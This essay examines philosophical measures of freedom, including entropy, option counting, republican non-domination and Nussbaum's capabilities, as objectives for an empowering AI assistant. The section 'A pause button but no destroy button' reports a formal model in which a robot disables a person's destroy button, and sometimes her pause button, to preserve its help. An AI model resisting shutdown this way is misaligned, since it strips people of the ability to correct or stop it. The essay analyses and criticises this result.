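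The philosopher Patrick Suppes had already connected freedom with information in *The Nature and Measurement of Freedom* (1996), which proposed entropy as a measure of freedom. If someone travels by train half the time, and by car and by bus a quarter of the time each, her choices have an entropy of 1.5 bits, slightly below the log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits they would have if she used all three equally. If each action leads with certainty to a different outcome, the entropy of a person's choices equals the information they carry about the next state, so for a single step it is the same as effective empowerment. It therefore has the same weakness of falling to zero when someone always makes the same choice.

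### Is freedom valuable whatever it is freedom to do?

Ian Carter defends a purely quantitative measure of freedom. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), he argues that freedom has non-specific value, meaning that its value is not just the sum of the values of the particular things one is free to do. Money is similar, since it is worth having before we know what we'll buy. One of Carter's reasons is that people are ignorant and can learn. If we protected only the options we already know to be good, we would lose others whose value nobody has discovered. Kreps's approach can't fully capture this reason because it starts from a list of the tastes a person might have.

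Carter counts combinations of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how this lets him say that a threat of punishment reduces freedom, although it doesn't physically stop anyone from breaking the law. Suppose a woman can break a window today or not, and go to choir practice tomorrow or not. She has four combinations. If the police will put her in a cell for breaking the window, she can still break it, but she can't break it and then go to choir, so she has three. Empowerment over both days also falls, from log₂ 4 = 2 bits to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

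Carter measures actions by the physical movements of bodies through space and time, so that the count doesn't depend on how we describe them. He denies that variety should count separately. He could say that a train and a car allow more different movements than two cars do, so the count already favours {train, red car}. But a physical measure seems to give more weight to waving one's arms than to marking a ballot paper. Matthew Kramer, in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), accepts that people can be more or less free overall, but holds that the measurement must reflect how significant their options are as well as how many they have.

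The Stanford entry raises the question of whether the concept of overall freedom adds anything once we weight options by other values. Perhaps we could just say that people should have the particular freedoms that are valuable. Ronald Dworkin and, in his later work, John Rawls take this view. They hold that freedom is not valuable as such, and that a demand for the greatest or most equal liberty is shorthand for a demand for an adequate list of particular liberties, chosen on other grounds.

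The case for an empowering assistant requires both that more freedom is better and that an assistant can provide more of it without judging what is worth doing. Carter supports both claims. Kramer can accept the first but not the second, while Dworkin rejects even the first. Carter seems right that a list of liberties will omit things nobody has thought of, which gives an assistant a reason not to close off options that look useless. But because this argument depends on our not knowing which options will matter, it is a weak reason to supply more of them when the same effort could go into something the person is known to need.

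### Seven axioms for goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham derive their measure of an individual's power from seven axioms. They begin with the numbers C_g, which give the discounted probability that the person would attain each possible goal g if she pursued it. The derivation has five steps:

1. Power depends only on how many goals have each value of C_g, and not on which goals they are (neutrality). It varies continuously and rises whenever any C_g rises. If a goal is equally attainable in two situations, it makes no difference to which of them offers more power (independence). By a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu, power then has the form I = F(Σ f(C_g)), where f and F are increasing functions.
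2. Adding a goal that she has no chance of attaining changes nothing. Hence f(0) = 0.
3. Moving some attainability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. If she would attain two goals with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, she would have more power with 0.7 and 0.3. The graph of f must therefore curve upwards.
4. Delaying every goal equally multiplies each C_g by the same number, and this must not change which situation offers more power. Given that f is also defined at zero, it has to be a power function, f(C) = αC^ζ with α positive. By step 3, ζ is greater than 1.
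5. If two parts of her life don't affect each other, and her goals are pairs with one goal from each part, her power over the whole is the sum of her power over the parts. Let X be the sum of C_g^ζ in one part and Y the sum in the other. The probability of attaining both goals in a pair is the product of the two probabilities, so the sum over all pairs is XY. F must therefore turn products into sums, which makes it a logarithm.

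In bits, the result is I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ. If she can attain with certainty any of two goals at work and any of four at home, she has eight possible pairs of goals and log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which is the sum of 1 bit for work and 2 bits for home.

The last step is exact only if delay doesn't matter. With γ = 0.9, a goal she is sure to attain one step from now has C_g = 0.9. If she can attain one such goal at work and another at home at the same time, the pair also has C_g = 0.9, but the proof requires 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The logarithm is still a natural choice, but the additivity axiom does not hold exactly with discounting.

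Here a goal can be more or less attainable, whereas Pattanaik and Xu's options are either available or not. *Weakness of will and the measurement of freedom* (Côté, 2020) argues for degrees on independent grounds, because a lack of willpower can make an option much harder to pursue without removing it. Unlike a count of options, C_g can reflect this added difficulty.

When each C_g is either 0 or 1, however, goal-attainment power is the logarithm of the number of goals a person can attain, and it satisfies counterparts of the 1990 axioms. Suppose she can attain only one goal. By neutrality, her power is the same whether that goal is to see her children or to light up a particular pattern of ten small lamps. This is the first 1990 axiom, with goals in place of options. The requirement that power rise with every C_g corresponds to the second axiom, and Heitzig and Potham's independence axiom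 corresponds to the third. Their other axioms specify how to treat uncertainty, delay and scale, and don't affect how two sets of goals compare when every goal in them can be attained with certainty. Neutrality is therefore as responsible for counting goals here as indifference among single options was for counting options in 1990.

Without neutrality, a designer could give each goal a weight w_g and use log₂ Σ w_g C_g^ζ. This formula fits most of the other axioms if the weight of a pair of goals is the product of their weights. The axiom in step 3 would have to change, because it also treats goals as equally important. As it stands, making a lamp pattern more certain while reducing her chance of seeing her children by the same amount counts as an improvement, as long as the pattern was already the more attainable of the two.

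Heitzig and Potham's practical reason for neutrality is that a robot can learn what leads to what more reliably than it can learn what things mean to people. Foster similarly concedes to Pattanaik and Xu that a measure isn't flawed for ignoring the quality of options if we know nothing about their quality. But Heitzig and Potham also suggest deriving the set of possible goals from what large language models have learned about the goals people generally have, and a robot with access to that knowledge would know something about the quality of options. If the set includes seeing one's children but leaves out the lamp patterns, somebody has already judged what matters, and neutrality applies only among the goals left in the set.

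### One chair or two

A count also depends on how finely we divide outcomes. Suppose Irene's garden door is locked and the robot's model has one state for her being in the house. Her empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the designer then refines the model to record which of two matching chairs she is sitting in, her empowerment rises to log₂ 2 = 1 bit, although nothing in the house has changed. Under the first model, unlocking the garden door would have added the same amount.

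This causes problems when a model is more detailed in some places than in others. If every outcome split into the same number of versions, each total would rise by the same number of bits and the robot's choices would stay the same. But suppose the house has four chairs, and the model records which one she uses but treats the garden as a single place. The robot can unlock the door or bring in two more chairs.

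| Model | Before | Door unlocked | Two more chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| House and garden are one state each | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One state for each chair, one for the garden | 2 | 2.32 | 2.58 |
| One state for each chair, four for the garden | 2 | 3 | 2.58 |

With the second model, a robot that maximizes empowerment leaves the door locked and fetches the chairs. Goal-attainment power gives the same figures if each state is a separate goal and Irene would certainly attain any goal within her reach. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that goals with many more variations than others, or much broader goals, can distort their measure. One variant avoids a separate list of goals by treating every state as its own goal, but its results then depend on how the designer divides up the states. They say independent testers should examine the model's level of detail, among other things, because a convenient choice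 could lead to wishful thinking.

Carter's physical units would at least measure the house and the garden in the same way, but they would also make a large garden worth more than a small one, and a long corridor worth more than a telephone. A designer who doesn't want to rely on them can split and merge outcomes in the model and check whether the robot's plan changes. If the plan switches from the door to the chairs, someone has to decide whether moving from one chair to another makes as much difference as going outside, and Irene can judge that better than the designer.

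## From 1997: freedom that depends on someone else's goodwill

If a robot unlocks Irene's garden door but keeps the key, she can use the garden only as long as the robot or the company that runs it is willing to let her. Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that someone in this position is unfree even if nobody ever locks the door.

### The kindly master

Pettit's standard example is a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. Pettit says she is unfree because the master could stop her whenever he chose, although on the negative view of liberty she seems largely free because she goes where she likes. He calls the master's power domination. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies to AI a definition from Pettit in which one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices the other is in a position to make. Ingham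 and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, trace the idea to much earlier writers such as Machiavelli and Algernon Sidney, who held that a man who serves "the best and gentlest man in the world" is still a slave.

Interference can also occur without domination. Pettit says an alcoholic may thank you for locking the drinks cupboard. Laws restrict people too, but he thinks they need not dominate citizens who control the government that makes them. For a republican, then, a robot that locks up Dana's cigarettes on her orders threatens freedom less than one that leaves Irene's door open as a favour.

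### Improbable or impossible

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that negative liberty can explain what is wrong with the slave's position. Suppose a slave, Lydia, and her free neighbour can each spend the day in any of eight places, which gives each of them log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. But Lydia has to flatter her master to keep her outings. The neighbour can go to any of the eight places whether or not they flatter the master, which makes 16 combinations. If the master would confine Lydia to the house for not flattering him, she has eight combinations with flattery and one without, for a total of nine. When combinations are counted, the neighbour has log₂ 16 = 4 bits and Lydia has log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17.

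Carter and Kramer also argue from probability. If there is a 1 per cent chance each day that the master will keep Lydia in, she loses little on any particular day. But the chance that he leaves her alone for a whole year is 0.99³⁶⁵, or under 3 per cent, so she can't promise to turn up for work every morning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think only the greater probability of interference can explain the fear and precariousness that republicans describe.

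Republicans answer that the probability of interference doesn't matter. Pettit writes that "improbability of the kind in question here does not make for inaccessibility." Suppose Lydia's master will certainly never interfere and doesn't care whether she flatters him. Carter and Kramer then have to say that she is as free as her neighbour, but Pettit does not have to.

Yet interference is never quite impossible. Any passer-by could stab you, and if that made you unfree to walk down the street, nobody would be free to do anything. Republicans therefore say that freedom requires that others be unable to interfere with impunity. The Stanford entry raises the question of whether it would be enough for 70 per cent of stabbings to lead to prosecution. Even if every stabbing were prosecuted, it adds, some would still happen and might make their victims unfree.

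Ingham and Lovett propose a different way to decide which possibilities count. They call the preferences a person might have his possible "types". We can ignore a type if nothing important would change once it became common knowledge that the person isn't of that type (everyone knew it, everyone knew that everyone knew it, and so on). A flatmate could hold you captive if he didn't mind going to prison. Everyone already assumes that he does mind, so we can ignore that possibility. A slave owner only has to cross a hot lawn and speak to his foreman. If everyone knew that he would never bother, his slave could stop flattering him, so we can't ignore the possibility that he would.

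Ingham and Lovett also discuss a husband who has the legal power to stop his wife from working. Even if she is certain that he would never use it, employers who are unsure of him won't try to recruit her, so she has less reason to train. They conclude that the husband dominates his wife however unlikely he is to interfere.

Jafarov and Huseynli (2022), in *Republican freedom, domination, and ignorability*, reply that this example switches from one obstacle to another. The husband may be certain not to interfere, but the employers are likely to turn his wife away, and that probability explains why she is unfree to work. They also describe a wife who is terminally ill and so depressed that she doesn't care whether she can leave the house. Everyone knows this, so nobody would act differently on learning that her husband would never lock her in. By Ingham and Lovett's test we can ignore his power,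 although he has as much of it as before.

The second objection seems stronger. Irene comes close to being such a case. The more completely she gives up on the garden, the less it matters to anyone whether her husband would let her out. Her loss of hope shouldn't be a reason to conclude that he doesn't dominate her. The Stanford entry treats it as unsettled whether republicans have found a separate concept of freedom, but both sides have reasons to want Lydia's master to lose his power. They disagree about whether his good character could ever make that unnecessary.

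### An assistant that can close what it opens

An assistant that drives Hugo to his class, his choir and his friend's house raises his empowerment from 2 bits to 3, and so would a ramp on the bus. As long as the assistant expects to keep driving him, its measure of his empowerment gives it no reason to prefer the ramp.

Goal-attainment power doesn't help either. Heitzig and Potham calculate a person's chance of attaining each goal partly from the robot's future behaviour. If the robot intends to keep driving Hugo, it therefore gives no weight to its ability to stop, much as a kind master might judge his slave's freedom by his own intentions. Pettit would want the ramp. So would Carter and Kramer if there were a real chance that the company would raise its prices or withdraw the service, or if Hugo had to stay on good terms with the company to keep his lifts.

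According to Hamilton, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithms used in government can't dominate anyone because a machine has no will, but accept that a bank's lending algorithm could "simply transmit the will of its creators". The company that controls Hugo's assistant could be his master, whether or not the assistant itself could be.

### A pause button but no destroy button

Heitzig and Potham asked whether their robot would let a person switch it off. In their model, one person has y bits of power while the robot is active and a smaller number, x bits, while it is paused or destroyed. The robot decides whether a pause button and a destroy button work. The person can undo a pause but not destruction. Since pausing and destroying the robot are among her possible goals, each working button adds 1 bit to her power. The robot assumes that at every step she will pause it with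 fixed probability p and destroy it with fixed probability q, and it always chooses the highest-scoring option.

The pause button adds one bit to her power all the time and removes y − x bits only while the robot is paused. If she destroys the robot, she loses those y − x bits permanently. For most values of the parameters, the robot leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. It disables both if she would pause it too often or has come to depend on it too much. In Heitzig and Potham's numerical example, her power is 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot leaves the pause button working if p is below about 1/11.

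That figure seems to rest on a slip. It follows if a moment at which she has I bits scores −1/I, which is the kind of score their proof uses. But with its parameters for inequality aversion set to 1, the objective they define earlier in the paper gives that moment a score of −2^(−I). If we use that score and ignore the robot's discounting, leaving the pause button on is better only if

(1 − p) · 2^(−(y+1)) + p · 2^(−(x+1)) < 2^(−y), and hence p < 1 / (2^(y−x) − 1).

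If the robot's help is worth 1 bit, it never has a reason to disable the pause button. If the help is worth 2 bits, she keeps the button only if she pauses the robot less than a third of the time, and if it is worth 10 bits, less than one step in 1,023. Someone who depends heavily on the robot can therefore keep her pause button only if she hardly ever uses it. The conclusion about the destroy button still holds after the correction. With 1 bit of help, a discount factor of 0.99 and p = 0.01, the robot disables that button if q is 0.01 and leaves it on if q is 0.001.

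*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) presents an earlier version of the model that does not measure power in bits, which may explain the slip. This version leads to a similar conclusion. If the person's power is 100 with the robot and she would destroy the robot with probability 0.001 at each step, the robot leaves both buttons on only if her power without it would be at least about 92.

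The model's assumptions matter more than these numbers. The robot always helps, since y is greater than x. The values of p and q are also fixed, so the person is as likely to destroy a robot that is working well as one that has gone wrong. The robot can therefore learn nothing from her wish to destroy it. But people want an off switch mainly in case the machine is doing harm, and the model leaves that case out.

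By Pettit's standard, a pause button doesn't make a person free if the robot can disable it, because the button works only as long as the robot chooses to leave it working. The robot can disable it at any step when the robot is active and she hasn't pressed the button. Once paused, the robot can't act, so she could escape its power in practice by never restarting it, provided that nobody else does. By Carter and Kramer's standard, she loses little freedom if the robot is almost certain to leave the button working. But the robot becomes less likely to do so the more she depends on it, so a heavily dependent person may be unfree by both standards.

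Heitzig and Potham also show that their robot would make binding commitments if it could, because people plan better when they know what it will do. Their proof assumes a single, perfectly rational person whose possible goals don't include having the robot commit itself. A binding promise to leave the pause button on would answer much of Pettit's objection, as long as the company couldn't release the robot from it. But in the proof, the robot commits to whatever it would have done anyway, so it would also promise to keep the destroy button off.

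Being dominated by the right sort of machine might be acceptable. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, suggests that we should not want to be so free that a friendly superintelligence could never stop us from committing an atrocity. The superintelligence should give us as much freedom as possible but keep the power to interfere when interfering is right, somewhat as parents do with children. Luck concedes that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and is not confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. The comparison also leaves out that children grow up, and that courts can take them away from a bad parent. People who could no longer remove the machine would have no such remedy if they had misjudged it.

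### Planning for its own failure

Heitzig and Potham propose a way to make people depend less on the robot, though they have not tested it. The robot would assume that at each step it has some chance of breaking down and doing nothing from then on, or of becoming corrupted and starting to minimize human power.

Suppose the robot has time either to drive Hugo to his three outings and to a swimming pool that no bus or taxi serves, or to get a ramp fitted to the bus. Each possible week is a separate goal.

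| Plan | While the robot works | After it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Drive Hugo | 16 possible weeks (4 bits) | 4 possible weeks (2 bits) |
| Get the ramp fitted | 8 possible weeks (3 bits) | 8 possible weeks (3 bits) |

Under the score −2^(−I), driving him gives −1/16 a week while the robot works and −1/4 a week after it breaks down, while the ramp gives −1/8 a week throughout. The robot will drive him if it expects never to break down, and will choose the ramp if more than a third of the discounted future comes after its breakdown. Heitzig and Potham suggest assuming a breakdown rate above 1 − γ, where γ is the robot's discount factor, so a γ of 0.99 a week means a rate above 1 per cent a week. If breakdowns are permanent, about half of the discounted future or more then comes after one, so the robot gets the ramp fitted.

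By the probability standard, this is an improvement only if the assumed rate is reasonable. If the robot is very reliable, Hugo gives up swimming to guard against something that will probably never happen. But the rate should include the chance that the company withdraws the service. Nobody knows that chance, and a cautious guess seems better than assuming it is zero.

A republican would say that the proposal gives Hugo no control, since a kind master might also prepare a slave for independence. But it does make control easier to get. If the robot drives Hugo, its help is worth 2 bits to him, and it has a reason to disable his pause button if he would use it more than a third of the time. Once he has the ramp, he loses nothing by pausing the robot, so it no longer has that reason to disable the button. If the robot assumes that it might become corrupted, it could also have a reason to leave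 the destroy button on, although Heitzig and Potham don't work this out.

### What would count as a check

Hamilton argues that people are free of domination by algorithms only if they can hold the algorithms and the companies behind them to account. Users should be able to see why a system recommends something and override it easily. Hamilton also adopts Sparks and Jayaram's proposal that citizens should be able to contest an automated system's actions by appealing to another system or to a human authority. An explanation alone doesn't check power, since Lydia's master could explain himself too. If an assistant refuses to unlock Irene's door, she needs to be able to appeal to someone outside the company's control who can overrule the assistant.

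Being able to leave is another possible check. Ingham and Lovett imagine an employer who threatens to fire a worker unless she dresses a certain way. In a perfectly competitive market she would go to another employer, so he would have no power over her. In practice, many workers can't easily quit. Hamilton thinks digital platforms are similarly hard to leave, because avoiding a company like Google could mean giving up most of the internet, even for work. People who leave still live under politicians whom other users elected. Hugo can leave his assistant freely if he has the ramp, or if a rival service would take him on at a similar price and the first company has to hand over what it knows about his needs.

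Hamilton also wants the people's representatives to regulate AI through international institutions, because AI companies operate across borders. When Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot that would stand for mayor, OpenAI blocked his access to end the bid. Hamilton grants that this may seem reasonable, but a company was trying to decide who could stand in an election.

Democratic control also has limits. Ingham and Lovett (2022) argue in *Domination and democratic legislation* that lawmaking authority, even when democratic, always creates a new site of domination, though they think republicans can still defend democratic procedures. If all of an assistant's users voted on its rules, Hugo would depend on their goodwill instead of the company's, because most of them might have no use for wheelchair access. He would still need a right of appeal and another assistant he could switch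 to.

Irene needs less than this. The robot can unlock the door and give her the key. Her empowerment is 1 bit whether she holds the key or the robot holds it and reliably unlocks the door when she asks, so a designer who wants her to have the key has to add that to the objective.

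## From 2000: a list of central capabilities or open-ended options?

The designer of an assistant that counts options would have to add several things by hand, including Irene's key. Karim needed company and Hugo needed a ramp, and somebody had to judge that each mattered more than dozens of extra pastimes. Martha Nussbaum thinks we should make such judgements openly and write them down. She published a list of central capabilities in *Women and Human Development* in 2000. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), she argued that we cannot use Sen's approach to tell a just society from an unjust one without such a list.

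### Ten capabilities and a threshold for each

Nussbaum simply numbers the ten capabilities, but they fall into four rough groups:

- The body: living a life of normal length; bodily health, including food and shelter; and bodily integrity, which covers moving freely from place to place, safety from assault, and choice in sex and reproduction.
- The mind: using one's senses, imagination and thought, with an adequate education; having emotions and attachments that fear has not blighted; and practical reason, which means forming a conception of the good and planning one's life.
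- Life with others: affiliation, which includes having one's equal worth recognized; and living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
- Play, and control over one's environment, both political (taking part in the choices that govern one's life) and material (holding property and seeking work on equal terms).

Nussbaum asks what a life worthy of human dignity must contain. In her view, a just society brings every citizen up to a threshold level of each capability. A society that neglects one capability to promote the others wrongs its citizens, however rich it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she regards the ten capabilities as incommensurable, so they have no relative weights and nobody may trade one off against another. A government may have to prioritize some capabilities temporarily, but it still owes people the others. Her theory leaves open what justice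 requires above the thresholds.

The aim is capability, not functioning. The American Amish think it wrong to take part in political life, so compulsory voting would violate their beliefs. A secure right to vote does not, and they endorse that right for other citizens.

Nussbaum also argues against the idea that freedom is good regardless of what it allows people to do. Motorcyclists might pay a lot to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote, and some would want to be paid to use it. She still holds that voting is a fundamental entitlement and riding without a helmet is not. If she is right, a designer can't weight options by counting them or by asking what people would pay for them. In a public discussion in 2001, Sen replied that freedom is always good in itself, though people can use it badly, just as men can misuse their strength. Nussbaum answered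 that some freedoms are unjust by definition, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race.

### Why Sen refuses a fixed list

Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, argues against a "fixed and final" list of capabilities. People assess capabilities for many purposes, from measuring poverty to judging human rights, and he thinks each purpose needs its own selection and weights. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, adds that a list from pure theory would leave the public less to discuss, and that theorists can't settle for all time what citizens may come to understand and value. He doesn't object to lists as such, and often names capabilities he thinks important.

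Nussbaum too expects to revise her list, and she leaves the details to each country's legislature and courts. For example, a free speech law that suits Germany might be too restrictive in the United States. The remaining disagreement is about whether philosophers should propose a list to a country that rejects part of it. Nussbaum says they should, because girls are entitled to an education even where most people think otherwise, and those who say so are contributing to public discussion.

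She seems right about that. But her answer relies on legislatures and courts to interpret the list, and an assistant's objective has no such institutions to interpret it. If a company trained one list into an assistant and sold it in fifty countries, users could dispute the list but not change it, which is close to what Sen feared.

The philosopher and economist Ingrid Robeyns proposed a procedure instead, in *Sen's Capability Approach and Gender Inequality* (2003). A researcher states her purpose, writes down and defends her list, explains how she arrived at it, chooses a level of detail that suits the purpose, and checks that she has left out nothing important. For gender inequality in Western societies, Robeyns arrived at fourteen capabilities, including mobility and control over one's own time. A lecturer on Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* doubts that this differs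 much from Nussbaum's practice, since both women present a list to educated audiences and amend it in response to objections. Their lists are indeed similar, but a designer could follow Robeyns's procedure with the people who will use the assistant, and could limit the list to the capabilities the assistant is likely to affect.

### Whether a list is paternalistic

Suppose Maya lives on the second floor and can no longer manage the stairs. Her council pays for a stairlift. She doesn't have to use it, so nobody has made her go out. But by choosing this over giving her the money, the council has decided that mobility is good for her.

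*Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?* (Carter 2014) examines three accounts of how capabilities relate to functionings, which imply different degrees of paternalism. Carter thinks capability theorists waver between them because they want to avoid both paternalism and fetishism, which is valuing a mere means when what matters is how people live. The first aim favours giving people capabilities and leaving the rest to them, while the second favours functionings. He argues that only a fourth account removes all traces of paternalism. It adds the non-specific value of freedom, so that an option can be worth having whatever the option is.

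This account most closely fits an assistant that counts options. But it removes only a mild form of paternalism, since a council that offers Maya a stairlift doesn't override any of her choices. If non-specific value were all that mattered, the council would have no reason to prefer the stairlift to anything else that gave her as many options.

A stronger form of paternalism appears when someone must function in a certain way to keep a capability. Claassen (2014), in *Capability Paternalism*, finds five categories of case in Nussbaum's work where a capability theory more or less has to promote functionings themselves, and warns that some of these categories tend to expand. For example, if Maya never does her exercises, in a year she may be too weak to use the stairlift. Protecting her mobility would then mean getting her to exercise, and the same argument could be made about her diet, sleep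 and drinking. Claassen argues that how far this goes depends on how high the thresholds are, how long the list of capabilities is, and how far we hold people responsible for losing capabilities through their own choices.

Counting options doesn't avoid this problem. A robot that maximizes Maya's empowerment over several years also has a reason to make her exercise, perhaps by keeping the television off until she has. It would be overriding her choices today to preserve her options for next year, even without judging which activities are good for her. Carter's fourth account removes the paternalism of selecting options, but a robot that followed it could still be paternalistic in preserving them.

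Some writers accept a little paternalism. In *Capabilitarianism*, Robeyns (2016) gives two reasons why a capability theory might promote functionings even for competent adults: people make systematic mistakes, often on impulse, and a welfare state may ask those it supports to learn to read or to speak a language they can work in. The second reason doesn't apply to an assistant that Maya pays for herself, since she owes it nothing in return. The first may justify reminding her to do her exercises, but it hardly justifies blanking her television.

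*Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being* (Begon 2015) instead makes control the goal of policy. Begon grants G. A. Cohen that people benefit from things they don't bring about themselves, but replies that a theory of what governments should provide need not be a complete theory of well-being. She applies this to one of Sen's examples, in which a disabled person can go out whenever she likes, either because kind volunteers always help or because servants must obey her. Sen treats the two cases alike, but Begon distinguishes them because the volunteers may lose interest and the person may have to court their goodwill. She notes that machines could replace the servants. For Maya, a stairlift that she controls is therefore better than neighbours who carry her down, even if they never refuse.

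### A formal model of benefit

Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, argued that researchers on algorithmic fairness had copied John Rawls's mistake of measuring resources. He proposed measuring capabilities instead, chosen through a participatory and democratic process. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, went further and used capabilities to define when an AI system benefits or wrongs a person. Applied to Maya, their model has four parts:

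1. She has resources x, personal characteristics c and social conditions s. By using her resources in a certain way, f, she achieves a bundle of functionings b = f(x; s, c). Her freedom Q is the set of all the bundles she could achieve.
2. A function r rates each bundle by the access it gives her to basic capabilities. With Nussbaum's list, r(b) consists of ten numbers.
3. A vector θ contains the ten minimum levels. Her real freedom Q* is the set of bundles in Q for which every number in r(b) is at least as high as its minimum.
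4. A function v rates each bundle against her own considered goals, again with several numbers, since she may be unable to compare family and music on one scale. M is the set of bundles in Q that no other bundle in Q beats. It contains the best lives open to her, as she sees it.

An interaction wrongs Maya if it empties Q*, or if it removes one of the lives in M without leaving her another that is at least as good by v. An interaction that does neither may still be wrong. These two tests are weaker than a ban on closing options, since a robot that locked one of Dana's rooms would pass both if she could live any of her best lives without that room.

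The model also distinguishes weak benefits, which improve only Q as judged by everyday preferences, from meaningful ones, which improve Q* as rated by r or M as rated by v. London and Heidari's example of a weak benefit is a smart speaker that plays music without the user having to pick up a phone. The panel of ten small lights would give most people a weak benefit at best.

Their definition of an improvement needs correcting. It requires that every old bundle have an equal or better one in the new set, and that some new bundle beat some old one. Suppose that without a stairlift no bundle gives Maya the minimum of mobility, so her Q* is empty. The stairlift gives her a bundle that meets every minimum. London and Heidari write that benefits of this sort will be the most significant, but Q* has no old bundle for the new one to beat, so by their formula her real freedom hasn't improved. The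 formula also counts doing nothing as a weak benefit whenever Q contains a better and a worse option, because the better one already beats the worse. Both faults disappear if the second requirement is that the new set contain a bundle that no old bundle equals or beats. Even then, someone who is below the minimum on two capabilities gains nothing in Q* when an assistant remedies only one, so a designer would have to track each shortfall separately.

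London and Heidari allow paternalism in rare cases. In their example, a man deep in conversation steps onto a downtown train, and a friend who knows he wants to go uptown pulls him off. They hold that this is justified if the friend knows what the man would choose on reflection, the man doesn't know a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and the means are proportionate. An assistant that can talk to Maya would seldom meet these conditions, because it can nearly always tell her what she has missed, and a goal-agnostic assistant would never meet them, because it doesn't know what she would choose on reflection.

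London and Heidari offer their model as a common vocabulary for engineers and ethicists. Ratti and Graves (2025) make a similar proposal for medicine in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*. They want people who audit medical AI tools to ask which central capabilities a tool affects, and whether its users' bodies, society and surroundings let them benefit from it. Neither proposal is meant to run inside a robot. Ratti and Graves also note that Nussbaum's threshold is unclear, and that technology can change what people take a capability to be, as social media have changed ideas of friendship. If designers came to accept hours of talk with a machine as affiliation, Maya's assistant could meet Nussbaum's threshold without anyone visiting her.

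### Whether a machine can apply a list

Heitzig and Potham object in a footnote that London and Heidari's approach requires a deep semantic understanding of the world and that the list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile.

The objection about understanding is now much weaker. A current language model can infer from a description of Maya's building that she can't get to her sister's or to the polling station, and identify which of Nussbaum's capabilities this limits. Deriving people's possible goals from language models, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, requires much the same understanding.

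Compiling the list is still hard. The people who marked replies for Sturgeon and colleagues didn't agree much, and they would probably also disagree about how much company is enough for Maya. Better models may not make the task much easier, because even a model that understood all of these people perfectly would have to use one threshold.

Ratings may also fail when a robot searches for plans that score well. It might find that a chatty program raises its estimate of Maya's affiliation more easily than visits from her sister do. Heitzig and Potham expect their own measure to miss some important aspects of power, so their robot favours high-scoring actions but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one. A robot that uses a list of capabilities would need the same restraint, and somebody should check its ratings with Maya.

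### Three plans for Maya

Suppose Maya's assistant can arrange one of three things. She can spend each day on any of eight activities at home, and she rarely sees her sister because neither of them can climb the stairs. A media system would add 56 films, games and concerts. A stairlift would add eight places in town. A residence far out of town has 128 activities in its house and level grounds, but her sister and friends could seldom visit her there.

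The table counts each activity or place as one option. The scores out of ten are invented, and the threshold for each capability is 5. Mobility is part of what Nussbaum calls bodily integrity.

| Plan | Options each day | Empowerment | Mobility | Affiliation | Play | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 | 3 bits | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Media system | 64 | 6 bits | 2 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
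| Residence | 128 | 7 bits | 7 | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| Stairlift | 16 | 4 bits | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

A robot that counts options chooses the residence and ranks the stairlift last of the three plans. A robot that added up the scores would also choose the residence. A robot that puts thresholds first chooses the stairlift, because only that plan brings all three capabilities up to 5. Nussbaum's rule against trade-offs excludes adding up the scores, since on her view better grounds and more games don't make up for too little company.

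Both targets depend on the designer's decisions. If the model distinguished 200 places in town instead of eight, the stairlift would give Maya 208 options, or 7.7 bits, and the robot that counts options would choose it too. If the threshold for affiliation were 4, both the residence and the stairlift would pass, and the thresholds alone wouldn't be enough to choose between them. But Maya and her sister can sensibly argue about whether a 4 is enough company, while how finely the model divides the map has little to do with her life.

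Now suppose Maya loves opera and would rather have the media system. Nussbaum's list concerns what a society owes its members, so a council can use it to decide to pay for stairlifts and not for opera. But if the savings are Maya's own, an assistant that bought the stairlift against her wishes would turn an entitlement into a duty. The assistant might reasonably suggest a month's trial of a hired stairlift before she decides, in case she has, like Irene, stopped wanting to go out because she can't. Her choice also fits London and Heidari's model, because the media system is a meaningful benefit if opera has a place in the lives she values most.

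### Thresholds first, open options above

A mixed design would first bring each basic capability up to its minimum and then pursue something more open-ended. A good reason for this order is that some capabilities are worth little without others. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who has no food.

London and Heidari's model is roughly of this kind. Once a person can function above all the minimums, London and Heidari generally judge help by her own life plan. A designer could instead have the robot count her options above the minimums. Counting would do less harm at that stage, because the robot could no longer neglect Maya's mobility to add films. But Maya can usually say what she wants next, so it would be odd to ignore her answer and count options instead.

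The count may be more useful as a warning. If none of the lives Maya now values requires her spare room, London and Heidari's conditions would let the assistant fill it with equipment. But in two years she might want to paint there or have a grandchild stay. An assistant that also counted her options would detect the loss and could at least ask her first.

If thresholds have strict priority and a year of the assistant's help would raise Maya's mobility from 4.8 to the threshold of 5, the assistant would have to work on that for the year before helping with anything else she wants. If her mobility could never reach 5, the assistant would never get to anything else. London and Heidari partly avoid this by letting thresholds depend on a person's characteristics, so that they are lower for someone whose profound disability keeps her from reaching the usual level. A designer would have to apply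 this carefully. Maya's mobility threshold shouldn't fall because she can't manage the stairs on her own, when a stairlift would let her use them.

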